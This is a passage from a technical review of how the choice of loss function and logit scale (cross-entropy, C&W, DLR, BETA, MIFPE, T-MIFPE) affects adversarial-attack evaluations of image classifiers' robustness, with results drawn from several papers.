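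Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that C&W and DLR may weaken an attack by discarding some of the logits. They also rewrite the cross-entropy gradient in a way that shows how close it is to C&W. For a correctly classified image with three classes,

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (1-p_{(1)})\,\nabla_x(z_{(2)}-z_{(1)}) + (1-p_{(1)}-p_{(2)})\,\nabla_x(z_{(3)}-z_{(2)})$$

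The first term of the cross-entropy gradient is the C&W gradient times a constant, and the second is a correction to it. At logits (5, 3, 1) their weights are 0.133 and 0.016, so the correction has about 12% of the weight of the C&W term. The correction matters most when several wrong classes are close together and disappears when one is far ahead of the others.

### High loss without a misclassification

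The attacked cat image from earlier had a lower cross-entropy than an image that was still classified correctly. This can happen because cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability. The mismatch between cross-entropy and whether the image is classified correctly can be much larger when there are more classes.

Cross-entropy can be higher on an image where the attack has failed than on one where it has succeeded, so an attack that maximises it can end up with the wrong image. With ten classes, for example, if the correct class has probability 0.11 and the other nine have about 0.099 each, the classifier is still correct and the loss is 2.21. If the correct class has probability 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51, the attack has succeeded, but the loss is only 0.71.

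When the loss is below $\log 2$, or 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the classifier must predict it. When the loss is above $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the correct class has a probability below $1/K$, so some other class must have a higher one. Between these two values, the prediction can be right or wrong. This ambiguous range grows with the number of classes, ending at 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand.

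Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace the mismatch to attacks reusing the kind of loss that training minimises. The classification error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and gradient methods cannot optimise a function that jumps between two values. Training therefore minimises a smooth loss that is never below the error, such as cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms. Lowering this upper bound limits the error, which is what a defender wants. An attacker wants to raise the error, and raising the upper bound does not guarantee that the error will rise.

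This argument shows that both kinds of output are possible, but not that both can occur near the same photograph. An invented example shows how they can. Suppose an attacker controls one quantity $\eta$ between −1 and 1, with the original image at $\eta = 0$, and the logits are $z_1 = 1$ for the correct class, $z_2 = 0.9 - 0.2\eta$ and $z_3 = 0.9\eta$.

| $\eta$ | Logits | Cross-entropy | Outcome |
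|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, 1.1, −0.9 | 0.813 | wrong |
| 0 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.821 | right |
| 1 | 1, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.973 | right |

Every adversarial example lies below $\eta = -0.5$, but the cross-entropy is highest at $\eta = 1$. Starting from the original image, PGD on the cross-entropy increases $\eta$ and fails. PGD on the C&W loss succeeds because class 2 is the runner-up, so the attack decreases $\eta$.

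Random restarts would sometimes let the cross-entropy attack succeed here, since it moves left when it starts below about −0.55. An attack should also check the predicted class at every step and keep any misclassified image it finds. If it returned only the image with the highest loss, it could discard an adversarial example it had already found.

C&W can fail in the same example. If the attack starts above $\eta = 0.82$, class 3 is the runner-up, and the attack moves to $\eta = 1$, where class 3 still trails by 0.1. The C&W loss has its maximum over the range at $\eta = -1$, which is the right place, but the search gets stuck on the wrong class.

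### Maximising the margin class by class

The remedy that Robey and colleagues propose, called BETA for "best targeted attack", deals with both failures. For each wrong class $j$ it keeps a separate perturbation and maximises $z_j - z_y$ on its own:

1. Start one perturbation for each wrong class.
2. Take a gradient step that raises $z_j - z_y$ for that class, and project the result back into the allowed region.
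3. After a set number of steps, keep the perturbation with the largest difference.

In the invented example, the run for class 2 moves left from any start and finds the mistake.

Robey and colleagues prove that if the largest difference over all classes and allowed perturbations is positive, the image that produces it is adversarial, and that otherwise no adversarial image exists. The proof assumes that the attack finds the true maximum. Gradient search on a neural network is not guaranteed to find it, so BETA still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. BETA also multiplies the computation by the number of wrong classes, which is nine on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, unless the evaluator leaves some out.

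On one CIFAR-10 network with standard PGD training, accuracy was 46.74% under ten-step PGD, 45.91% under forty-step PGD and 43.64% under ten-step BETA. BETA takes ten steps for each of the nine incorrect classes, or 90 gradient steps in total, so it used more computation than either PGD attack. But quadrupling the PGD steps lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, which suggests that PGD would not have matched BETA with extra steps alone.

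Thirty-step BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack against nine leading CIFAR-10 defences. With the same number of steps, a targeted attack from AutoAttack did slightly better than BETA on eight of the nine and tied on the other. BETA's theory therefore did not yield a stronger attack than existing ones, but it helps explain why targeted margin attacks already worked well.

A loss that works well for an attack can still be a poor score for comparing networks. Suppose network A classifies 100 attacked images correctly, with a C&W loss of −0.01 on each. Network B misclassifies 99 of them, with a loss of 0.001 on each, and classifies the other correctly, with a loss of −100. B looks far more robust because its average loss is about −1.0, compared with −0.01 for A, but its robust accuracy is 1% and A's is 100%.

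Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that a network with almost no robust accuracy can have a lower worst-case loss than a perfectly robust one. This holds for cross-entropy, margin losses and DLR, even when one computes the worst-case loss exactly. The only losses that always rank networks by robust accuracy are the classification error and versions of it that are rescaled or shifted by an amount depending on the label. When they attacked trained CIFAR-10 networks, Le and colleagues also found pairs in which the network with the lower cross-entropy had the higher error. An evaluator can use any loss to find adversarial examples but should then measure robustness by counting misclassifications.

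### The comparison of seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven objectives, about four years before the DLR loss. Their attack has no fixed perturbation limit. It looks for the smallest change that makes the network choose a target class $t$, by minimising

$$\lVert\delta\rVert + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image, $f$ is an objective that falls as the target class gains, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. They measured the change by its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

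They tested each objective on 1,000 random MNIST images, searching for the best $c$ in 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each. The table gives results for one of their three ways of keeping pixel values valid. The mean change is calculated from successful attacks only.

| Objective | Computed from | Mean change, random target | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
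| $f_1$: cross-entropy | Probabilities | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| $f_2$: probability margin, stopping at zero | Probabilities | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| $f_3$: smoothed probability margin | Probabilities | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| $f_4$: shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | Probabilities | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| $f_5$: logarithm of the target's probability | Probabilities | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
| $f_6$: logit margin, stopping at zero | Logits | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
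| $f_7$: smoothed logit margin | Logits | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

The objective $f_2$ has the smallest mean change only because it failed on 56% of the images, presumably the harder ones. Among the objectives that always succeeded, $f_6$, which became the C&W loss, needed the smallest change. With a random target, cross-entropy needed changes about 25% larger than $f_6$ did.

Carlini and Wagner use the constant $c$ to explain the differences. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. For $f_1$, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to get the attack moving is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large later on, when it makes the attack move towards the target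 class with little limit on the size of the change. The gradient of a logit margin stays about the same size throughout, so a single value of $c$ works the whole way.

An objective based on probabilities can still work well, as $f_5$ did nearly as well as the logit objectives. Taking the logarithm mostly corrects the small gradients that probabilities can produce. When the target's probability is one in a million, the gradient of that probability with respect to the target's logit is also about one in a million, but the gradient of its logarithm is almost 1.

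(The formulas in the paper need some repair. The one printed for $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so the table assumes the evident intention. The one for $f_1$ names the target class, but a tiny gradient near the original image fits the cross-entropy of the correct class.)

This explanation also limits what the comparison implies for PGD. An attack that adds a distance penalty depends on the size of the gradient, but PGD with a fixed perturbation limit and sign steps does not, unless the gradient is exactly zero. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) examines the zero-gradient case for attacks with a distance penalty. It reports 100% success with the logit margin on two small CIFAR-10 networks and warns that objectives built on softmax outputs can stall when the loss reaches zero.

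### How AutoAttack combines losses and searches

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack for each new defence. Two of its four attacks use APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. APGD starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising. After each halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

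Using different losses and search methods matters because each of the four attacks fails badly on some networks. The last column gives the largest gap, over 49 networks without random components, between the robust accuracy measured with that attack and the lowest measured with any of the four.

| Part | What it does | Setting | Largest gap to the best part |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Raises the loss within the limit | One run of 100 steps | 89 points |
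| APGD on targeted DLR | Raises each target class in turn | 100 steps for each of nine targets | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake | 100 steps for each of nine targets | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Tries random square patches, using scores but no gradients | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They cover all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of those on ImageNet.

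Croce and Hein ran untargeted APGD on 43 networks with 100 steps and five restarts, changing only the loss. Mean robust accuracy, which is lower when the attack is stronger, was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with C&W and 48.53% with DLR.

A few networks account for most of the advantage over cross-entropy. On one CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, accuracy under attack was 85.58% with cross-entropy and below 0.2% with C&W. That network and two others supply about three quarters of the 4.54-point difference between the two means. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy was the strongest of the three losses, reducing accuracy to 44.56%, compared with about 45.6% for C&W and 46.03% for DLR. Changing the loss helps on the occasional network where cross-entropy fails completely, so an evaluator who tests one ordinary adversarially trained network may see no benefit.

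The case for DLR over C&W is similar. C&W was slightly stronger on most of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, usually by less than a point. With the best of seven PGD and APGD runs for each loss, C&W was 21 points weaker than DLR on one network and never more than 5 points stronger on any. With APGD alone, the gap on that network was about 27 points. With plain PGD, the two losses had almost identical mean results, so DLR's small lead in the averages also depends on the optimiser.

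The ensemble still includes cross-entropy partly because of defences that add randomness to the network. In all nine tests of such defences, APGD did better with cross-entropy than with DLR. Croce and Hein suggest that this is because a narrow misclassification may disappear when the network draws new random numbers, and cross-entropy keeps lowering the correct class's probability.

### A ranking that reverses

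Two CIFAR-10 defences show how a poor choice of loss can distort a comparison. One is a network published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019, and the other was trained with TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. The perturbation limit is 0.031 for both.

| Evaluation | Atzmon and colleagues | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 81.30% | 84.92% |
| APGD on cross-entropy, one run | 79.67% | 55.28% |
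| APGD on cross-entropy, five restarts | 78.94% | 55.08% |
| APGD on C&W, five restarts | about 40.0% | about 53.9% |
| APGD on DLR, five restarts | 44.50% | 54.04% |
| APGD on targeted DLR, nine targets | 41.16% | 53.10% |
| Full AutoAttack | 40.22% | 53.08% |

Under the cross-entropy attack, the first network is 24 points more accurate than the second, but under AutoAttack it is 13 points less accurate. The first network's drop from 79.67% to 40.22% cannot be attributed to the loss alone, because AutoAttack also tries nine target classes and adds two attacks of other kinds. In the three rows with five restarts, where only the loss changes, replacing cross-entropy with C&W lowers the first network's accuracy by about 39 points and the second's by about one. Cross-entropy fails on the first network because the network's logits are so large that nearly all the computed gradients are zero.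 An evaluator can test for this by rescaling the logits.

Plain C&W was slightly stronger than the whole AutoAttack ensemble on the first network, so a simpler attack can sometimes lower the upper bound that AutoAttack gives on robust accuracy.

The effect of trying more classes is clearer on other networks. Untargeted DLR reduced the accuracy of a defence by Kim and Wang to 48.41%, and the targeted form reduced it to 35.93%. The targeted form was stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, but it also used more computation, with nine runs rather than five. On MNIST, the untargeted form was stronger on six of nine networks, by at most 1.41 percentage points.

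### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to fix cross-entropy as well as replace it. Yu and colleagues divide the logits by the gap between the largest two, treat that gap as a constant when computing the gradient, and then apply cross-entropy. Their newest version multiplies the result by a factor they chose by analysing rounding error. They report that it outperforms ordinary cross-entropy, C&W and DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

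Rescaling changes the weights on the classes as well as the numerical precision. For logits (5, 3, 1), the gap between the top two is 2, and dividing by it gives logits (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) and probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The third class now receives 27% of the total weight on wrong classes, up from 12%. Unlike C&W, the rescaled loss uses every class, so a better result could come from more accurate gradients, the extra classes or both.

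Robust accuracy measured with a cross-entropy attack can still overstate a defence's robustness. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) tests networks trained to keep images far from the decision boundary. One network had a robust accuracy of 13.17% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under AutoAttack, while an ordinarily trained baseline had 0% under both. The paper describes the training method as significantly improving robustness over the baseline, but this network outperformed the baseline only under the weaker test. AutoAttack differs from APGD in more than its loss, so the result does not show which part of AutoAttack found the remaining adversarial examples.

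*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) first ran each attack with the largest possible perturbation limit, 255/255, which is a useful check on the attack. At this limit an attacker can replace the image with any other, so the true robust accuracy is 0% for any network that can output more than one class. Any remaining accuracy is therefore due to the attack failing, however robust the network is at smaller limits. APGD with cross-entropy did not reach 0% on one network, CaiT-C, even after extensive tuning.

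The evaluators switched to what they call a modified DLR loss. Its formula has no denominator, so it is the C&W loss and, unlike DLR, it changes with the scale of the logits. Giving only the name of a loss in a report can therefore mislead readers who want to repeat the test.

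## Checking the scale of the logits and the precision of the arithmetic

Cross-entropy attacks fail on Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network because its large logits make nearly every computed gradient zero. An evaluator can check for this fault by rescaling the logits during the attack, which changes the gradients but not the predicted class.

### How the cross-entropy gradient disappears

Differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives the correct class a weight of $p_y - 1$ and every other class a weight of $p_i$, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is

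$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is confident and correct, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every weight in this sum is small. The weights can even be zero in 32-bit arithmetic, though they never are in exact arithmetic. The table shows how the weights change as the correct logit's lead over the runner-up grows, assuming that all other classes have much lower logits.

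| Gap | Exact weight on the correct class | Stored weight on the correct class | Stored weight on the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | $-2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 110 | $-1.7 \times 10^{-48}$ | 0 | 0 |

At a gap of 5, the stored weights are accurate to a few parts in a million. When the gap exceeds about 17, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1, so the first term of the gradient becomes zero while the runner-up's term remains nonzero.

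The attack then follows the runner-up's logit alone instead of the difference between the two logits, which can reverse the attack's direction. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the correct logit at a rate of 0.8 and the runner-up's at 0.5. Brightening widens the gap, so the attack should darken the pixel. Without the correct logit's term, the computed gradient is positive, so PGD brightens the pixel.

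The weights lose accuracy before this point. At a gap of 15, the exact weight on the correct class is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, and 32-bit numbers just below 1 are $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. The stored weight can therefore be wrong by ten per cent or more, which is enough to flip the sign of the gradient for pixels that affect both logits almost equally.

At a gap of 110, the runner-up's probability is also too small to store. Yu and colleagues put the 32-bit limit at a gap of 103.28, and rounding to the nearest number extends it to about 104. Some hardware treats the smallest numbers as zero, which lowers the limit to about 87. Pixel gradients can become zero at even smaller gaps, because computing them multiplies the weights by the derivatives of every layer.

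PGD's sign steps work when gradients are tiny but not when they are zero. If all the gradients are zero, the attack returns its random starting image, so the evaluator measures accuracy under random noise. Attacks limited by the $\ell_2$ norm usually divide the gradient by its length, which also corrects for small gradients but not for zero ones.

This failure affects only images that the network classifies correctly. Once a wrong class's logit leads by 20, $p_y$ is close to 0 and the weight on the correct class is close to −1, so the gradient is large again. Saturation therefore makes an attack miss adversarial examples, which inflates robust accuracy.

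The limits depend on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, the first term vanishes at a logit gap of about 8 and the remaining terms at about 17. Croce and Hein note that some researchers have proposed using this format. With 64-bit numbers, the limits are about 37 and 744. Repeating a cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic is therefore a simple but slower check, which fails only if the logits are extremely far apart.

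### Why training makes logits grow

Classifiers usually learn from one-hot labels, which give probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to all others. Softmax cannot produce those values from finite logits. Once the network classifies an image correctly, multiplying the logits by any constant above 1 lowers the loss. For logits (5, 3, 1) with the first class correct, the loss is 0.143. Doubling the logits reduces it to 0.018, and quadrupling them to 0.0003. The loss approaches zero as the logits are scaled up, so no finite logits minimize it.

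Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, calculated the speed of this growth in a simplified model, where training moves the logits of a single image directly. After a long training time $t$, the logit margin is approximately

$$\log\big(Kwt + 1 - (K-1)\log(K-1)\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $w$ is the image's weight in the loss. The margin grows without limit, but slowly: training for ten times as long adds only about 2.3.

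A real network uses the same weights for many images, including some that it misclassifies. A large enough scale raises the loss on those images, which limits how large the logits grow during training. Adversarial training produces many such images. In Kanai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with standard adversarial training, the average logit margin on attacked training images was 3.66 for a small network and 6.96 for a larger one. Individual images can have margins far above the average, but these figures suggest that saturation is unusual in such networks. That fits the earlier result that cross-entropy worked as well as the margin losses on Mądry and colleagues' network.

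A defender can also produce large logits without any such growth, deliberately or by accident, by multiplying the last layer by a constant. This may make the classifier much harder to attack with cross-entropy.

### Dividing the logits of one network

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on Atzmon and colleagues' network. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 before computing the cross-entropy. For each divisor, they ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with a perturbation limit of 0.031. They also measured the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero on correctly classified images.

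With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness, without changing the attack's loss function, its number of steps or the network's decisions.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect on the same network. After 100 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 79.12% with ordinary cross-entropy, 40.15% with cross-entropy on logits rescaled separately for each image, and 40.07% with C&W. Almost all of C&W's 39-point advantage over ordinary cross-entropy on this network is therefore due to the scale of the logits.

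Replacing cross-entropy does not help if the new loss also saturates. GAMA-PGD, an attack whose loss uses softmax probabilities, left the network at 79.69%.

Croce and Hein's results show a similar pattern for an MNIST network trained with the same defence. Its clean accuracy was 99.35%. APGD reduced this to 99.10% with cross-entropy and 94.16% with targeted DLR, and the full set of attacks in AutoAttack reduced it to 90.85%. When an attack lowers accuracy by only a quarter of a point with one loss and by five points with another, there is good reason to check the gradients for zeros.

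### Which attacks depend on the scale

An attack is scale-invariant if multiplying all the logits by a positive constant leaves its steps unchanged. DLR has this property because its denominator scales with the logits. FAB, AutoAttack's search for the smallest successful change, also has it because it estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing a logit difference by the size of its gradient, so the constant cancels.

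The C&W loss is not scale-invariant, and Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients. In practice, sign steps work across a very wide range of scales, because C&W's weights on the two classes do not shrink as the gap between their logits grows. Multiplying the logits by 10,000 would make cross-entropy useless for the attack on most images but leave PGD's steps on C&W unchanged.

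The scale of the logits has a larger effect on Carlini and Wagner's original attack, which includes a distance penalty. In that attack, multiplying the logits by ten has the same effect as multiplying the constant $c$ by ten, so a value of $c$ tuned for one network may work poorly for another.

A scale-invariant attack can still fail for other reasons. One CIFAR-10 defence, by Xiao and colleagues, makes the classifier's output jump abruptly as the pixels change, so the gradient is a poor guide at any scale. FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while APGD on targeted DLR reduced it to 32.34%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and a longer run reached 8.0% on 500 images.

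### When larger logits help the attack

Scale affects cross-entropy even when nothing rounds to zero, because it changes how the loss weights the wrong classes. The table shows the effect of multiplying all the logits by a constant when there are ten classes, with a logit of 0.6 for the correct class, 0.4 for the runner-up and 0 for each of the other eight. The weights shown omit the constant as a factor, which scales them all equally and so doesn't affect sign steps.

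| Factor | Gap to the runner-up | Runner-up's share of the weight on wrong classes | Stored weight on the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 11.5% | −0.895 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 15.7% | −0.839 |
| 10 | 2 | 87.2% | −0.134 |
| 100 | 20 | nearly 100% | 0 |

With a small factor, the attack raises all nine wrong classes almost equally, even though eight of them have logits well below the runner-up's. With a factor of 10, it concentrates on the runner-up, much as C&W does. With a factor of 100, the gap reaches 20 and the weight on the correct class rounds to zero. An evaluator may therefore need to scale up the logits of one network and scale down those of another.

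Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) is a defence whose logits seem to need multiplying before an attack. During training, it gives more weight to images that PGD can make the network misclassify in fewer steps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) trained a GAIRAT network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with its logits multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100. They ran the same test on networks trained with standard adversarial training and with friendly adversarial training (FAT), which uses milder adversarial examples.

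| Training method | 20-step PGD, factor 1 | 20-step PGD, factor 10 | PGD+, factor 1 | PGD+, factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

PGD+ takes 40 steps from each of five random starts. The figures for factor 1 come from earlier papers and those for factor 10 from Hitaj and colleagues' own runs, so small differences may not mean much. But the change for GAIRAT is about ten points, and it reverses the ranking. GAIRAT is seven points ahead of standard adversarial training under ordinary 20-step PGD, but almost three points behind when we compare each network's lowest figure in the table.

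The same factor made the attack far weaker on FAT. Despite its extra steps and restarts, PGD+ left slightly more images correctly classified than 20-step PGD did, which suggests that the search had failed. An evaluator who tried only a factor of 10 would have greatly overestimated that defence's robustness.

Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplying the logits restored GAIRAT's gradients. They cite Croce and Hein's experiment in support, but Croce and Hein divided the logits. Multiplying the logits brings the probabilities closer to saturation, so saturation cannot explain why the attack improved.

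A more likely explanation is that GAIRAT's logit margins are very small. Kanai and colleagues measured an average margin of 0.26 on attacked training images for a small GAIRAT network, compared with 3.66 for standard adversarial training. The average was 0.03 for MAIL, a related method that gives more weight to images with small probability margins. When margins are this small, cross-entropy can spread its weight over many wrong classes, as in the example above, and a larger factor concentrates it on the closest one. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

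Kanai and colleagues also ran the scaling attack on both defences, with factors of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Robust accuracy tended to fall as the factor rose. Their tests of other attacks on the small CIFAR-10 networks fit the same explanation, since switching from cross-entropy to C&W also concentrates the attack on the runner-up class.

| Attack | Standard | GAIRAT | MAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, 100 steps | 52.5% | 62.0% | 55.0% |
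| PGD on C&W, 100 steps | 50.0% | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| SPSA, 100 steps | 56.8% | 47.4% | 49.1% |
| AutoAttack | 48.0% | 37.7% | 39.6% |

GAIRAT is 9.5 points more robust than standard adversarial training when measured with cross-entropy, but 10.3 points less robust when measured with AutoAttack. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to C&W accounts for 22 of the 24 points between GAIRAT's cross-entropy and AutoAttack figures.

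SPSA estimates gradients from random trial steps. It was a weaker attack than cross-entropy PGD against standard adversarial training but a much stronger one against GAIRAT and MAIL. Kanai and colleagues take this as evidence that GAIRAT and MAIL mask gradients. But researchers often use SPSA with a logit-based loss, so the loss may explain part of the difference.

The scaling attack cannot replace AutoAttack. On SOVR, Kanai and colleagues' own defence, robust accuracy was higher under the scaling attack than under AutoAttack. Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on their GAIRAT network, and they call their attack suboptimal because it depends on finding a single good scaling factor.

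### A procedure for the scaling test

The experiments suggest a test that an evaluator can add to any PGD attack on cross-entropy:

1. On correctly classified test images, record the gap between the two largest logits and the share of pixel gradients that are exactly zero.
2. Choose factors on both sides of 1, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Include one that brings the median gap close to 1.
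3. For each factor, multiply the logits before softmax and run the attack with the same perturbation limit, number of steps and number of restarts.
4. Classify every resulting image with the original network.
5. Count an image as lost if the attack succeeded with any of the factors, and report the accuracy for each factor as well as this worst-case accuracy.

The last step matters because the attack may need different factors for different images. If 50 of 100 images survive with a factor of 0.1 and 48 survive with a factor of 10, only 42 might survive both. Hitaj et al. and Kanai et al. report accuracy for one factor at a time, so combining the factors could have lowered the accuracies further.

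Using six factors also gives the attack six times as many random starts, and extra starts can lower robust accuracy on their own. For a fair comparison, the unscaled attack needs the same total number of random starts.

If accuracy falls at factors below 1 and many gradients are zero, this suggests saturation. Running the unscaled attack in 64-bit arithmetic can confirm this if the gaps between logits are within its range. If accuracy falls at factors above 1, the attack's gradient was probably spread over too many classes. If accuracy barely changes, scale is probably not the problem, but the gradients may still be misleading for another reason, as in Xiao and colleagues' defence.

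### Choosing a new scale at every step

A single factor cannot suit every image, and the gap between the top two logits also changes during the attack. The rescaled cross-entropy described earlier sets the scale anew at each step. Yu and Xu introduced it in 2023 as MIFPE, for "Minimize the Impact of Floating-Point Errors":

$$L_{\mathrm{MIFPE}}(z, y) = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{T\,z}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}},\; y\right), \qquad T = 1$$

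With $T = 1$, the gap after rescaling is always 1, whether it was 0.2 or 110 before, so the top probability can't exceed $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.731. As long as the network classifies the image correctly, the weight on the correct class has magnitude at least 0.269 before it is multiplied by the scale factor, so it can't round to zero through saturation.

Yu and Xu chose $T = 1$ by experiment. The 2025 version, T-MIFPE, replaces it with a value $t^*$ that the attack recalculates at every step. To derive this value, Yu and colleagues set an upper bound on the relative rounding error in the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two logits. While the image is still correctly classified, the bound is smallest when

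$$\frac{t}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}\left(1 - p_{(1)}\right)$$

is largest, where $p_{(1)}$ is the top probability after rescaling. If $t$ is too small, the fraction is small, and if it is too large, $1 - p_{(1)}$ is close to zero. The printed formula for $t^*$ contains quantities that themselves depend on $t$, so a program has to solve it numerically.

With two classes, the best value of $t$ satisfies $t = 1 + e^{-t}$, which gives about 1.28. The expression is then only 3.5% larger than at $t = 1$, so the error bound barely improves. With ten classes and the nine wrong ones tied, the best value is about 2.10 and the expression is 43% larger than at $t = 1$.

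After an image is misclassified, T-MIFPE switches to another rule, which raises the scale as far as possible without the correct class's probability becoming zero. This barely affects robust accuracy, because the image already counts as misclassified.

Two other attacks, Jitter and MIFPE, also remove the scale. Jitter divides the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiplies them by a fixed constant and then applies softmax. It also adds random noise to the output to make the attack try more classes. Dividing by the largest absolute logit removes the scale, but it makes the attack change when the same constant is added to every logit. For example, (5, 3, 1) becomes (1, 0.6, 0.2), while (105, 103, 101) becomes about (1, 0.98, 0.96). MIFPE avoids this by dividing by a difference between logits, which the added constant doesn't change.

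Scale-invariant PGD uses the angle between the network's features $h$ and each class's weights $w_k$. The angle stays the same if either is multiplied by a positive constant. But the angle also doesn't depend on differences in length between the classes' weights, so the class with the smallest angle may not have the largest logit. An evaluator still needs the original logits to decide whether the attack succeeded.

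### How much the rescaled losses gain

Yu and colleagues compared the losses using 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a gradually shrinking step size. The table shows robust accuracy for five of their networks, the first four for CIFAR-10 and the last for ImageNet. The AutoAttack figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and took at least 4,900 steps to compute.

| Network | Cross-entropy | C&W | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
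|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.06% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

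T-MIFPE beat cross-entropy on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks tested under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, by 39 points on Atzmon and colleagues' network and by 0.6 to 3.2 points on the others. It beat C&W by 0.4 to 2.2 points on 14 networks and was 0.05 points weaker on Atzmon and colleagues'. It also used far fewer steps than AutoAttack and came within 0.4 points of it on 14 networks.

The exception was a network trained with MMA, a method that tries to move images away from the decision boundary. An evaluator who relied on the T-MIFPE loss alone would have overstated this network's robust accuracy by more than seven points compared with AutoAttack.

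MIFPE already gave most of the improvement. T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by at most another 0.19 points, and it was slightly weaker than MIFPE on both ImageNet networks. GAMA-PGD was stronger than T-MIFPE on four of the five networks trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, so the advantage over other losses may not carry over to tasks with many classes.

Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to floating-point errors. This explanation is convincing for Atzmon and colleagues' network, which has zero gradients, but less convincing for the other networks. If the other networks' logit gaps are near the averages of 4 to 7 that Kanai and colleagues measured for standard adversarial training, 32-bit arithmetic is accurate enough. The changed weights on the wrong classes could instead account for an improvement of one to three points. Running ordinary cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic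 would help separate the two causes, because it would remove most of the rounding error without changing the class weights. Yu and colleagues do not report such a run.

Croce and Hein's experiment, which used a simple fixed divisor, independently supports the large gain on Atzmon and colleagues' network. The evidence for the smaller gains comes from Yu and colleagues' own comparison, and the MIFPE and T-MIFPE papers have the same first author. The comparison used one fixed random seed and only untargeted attacks. The largest gain of T-MIFPE over MIFPE on CIFAR-10 is 19 of the 10,000 test images.

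The printed results also contain at least one error. For one MNIST network, the accuracies are 93.06% with cross-entropy and 93.07% with T-MIFPE, but the stated change is a fall of 0.19 points. An evaluator can check whether either loss helps by running it and ordinary cross-entropy on the same network with the same number of steps and restarts.

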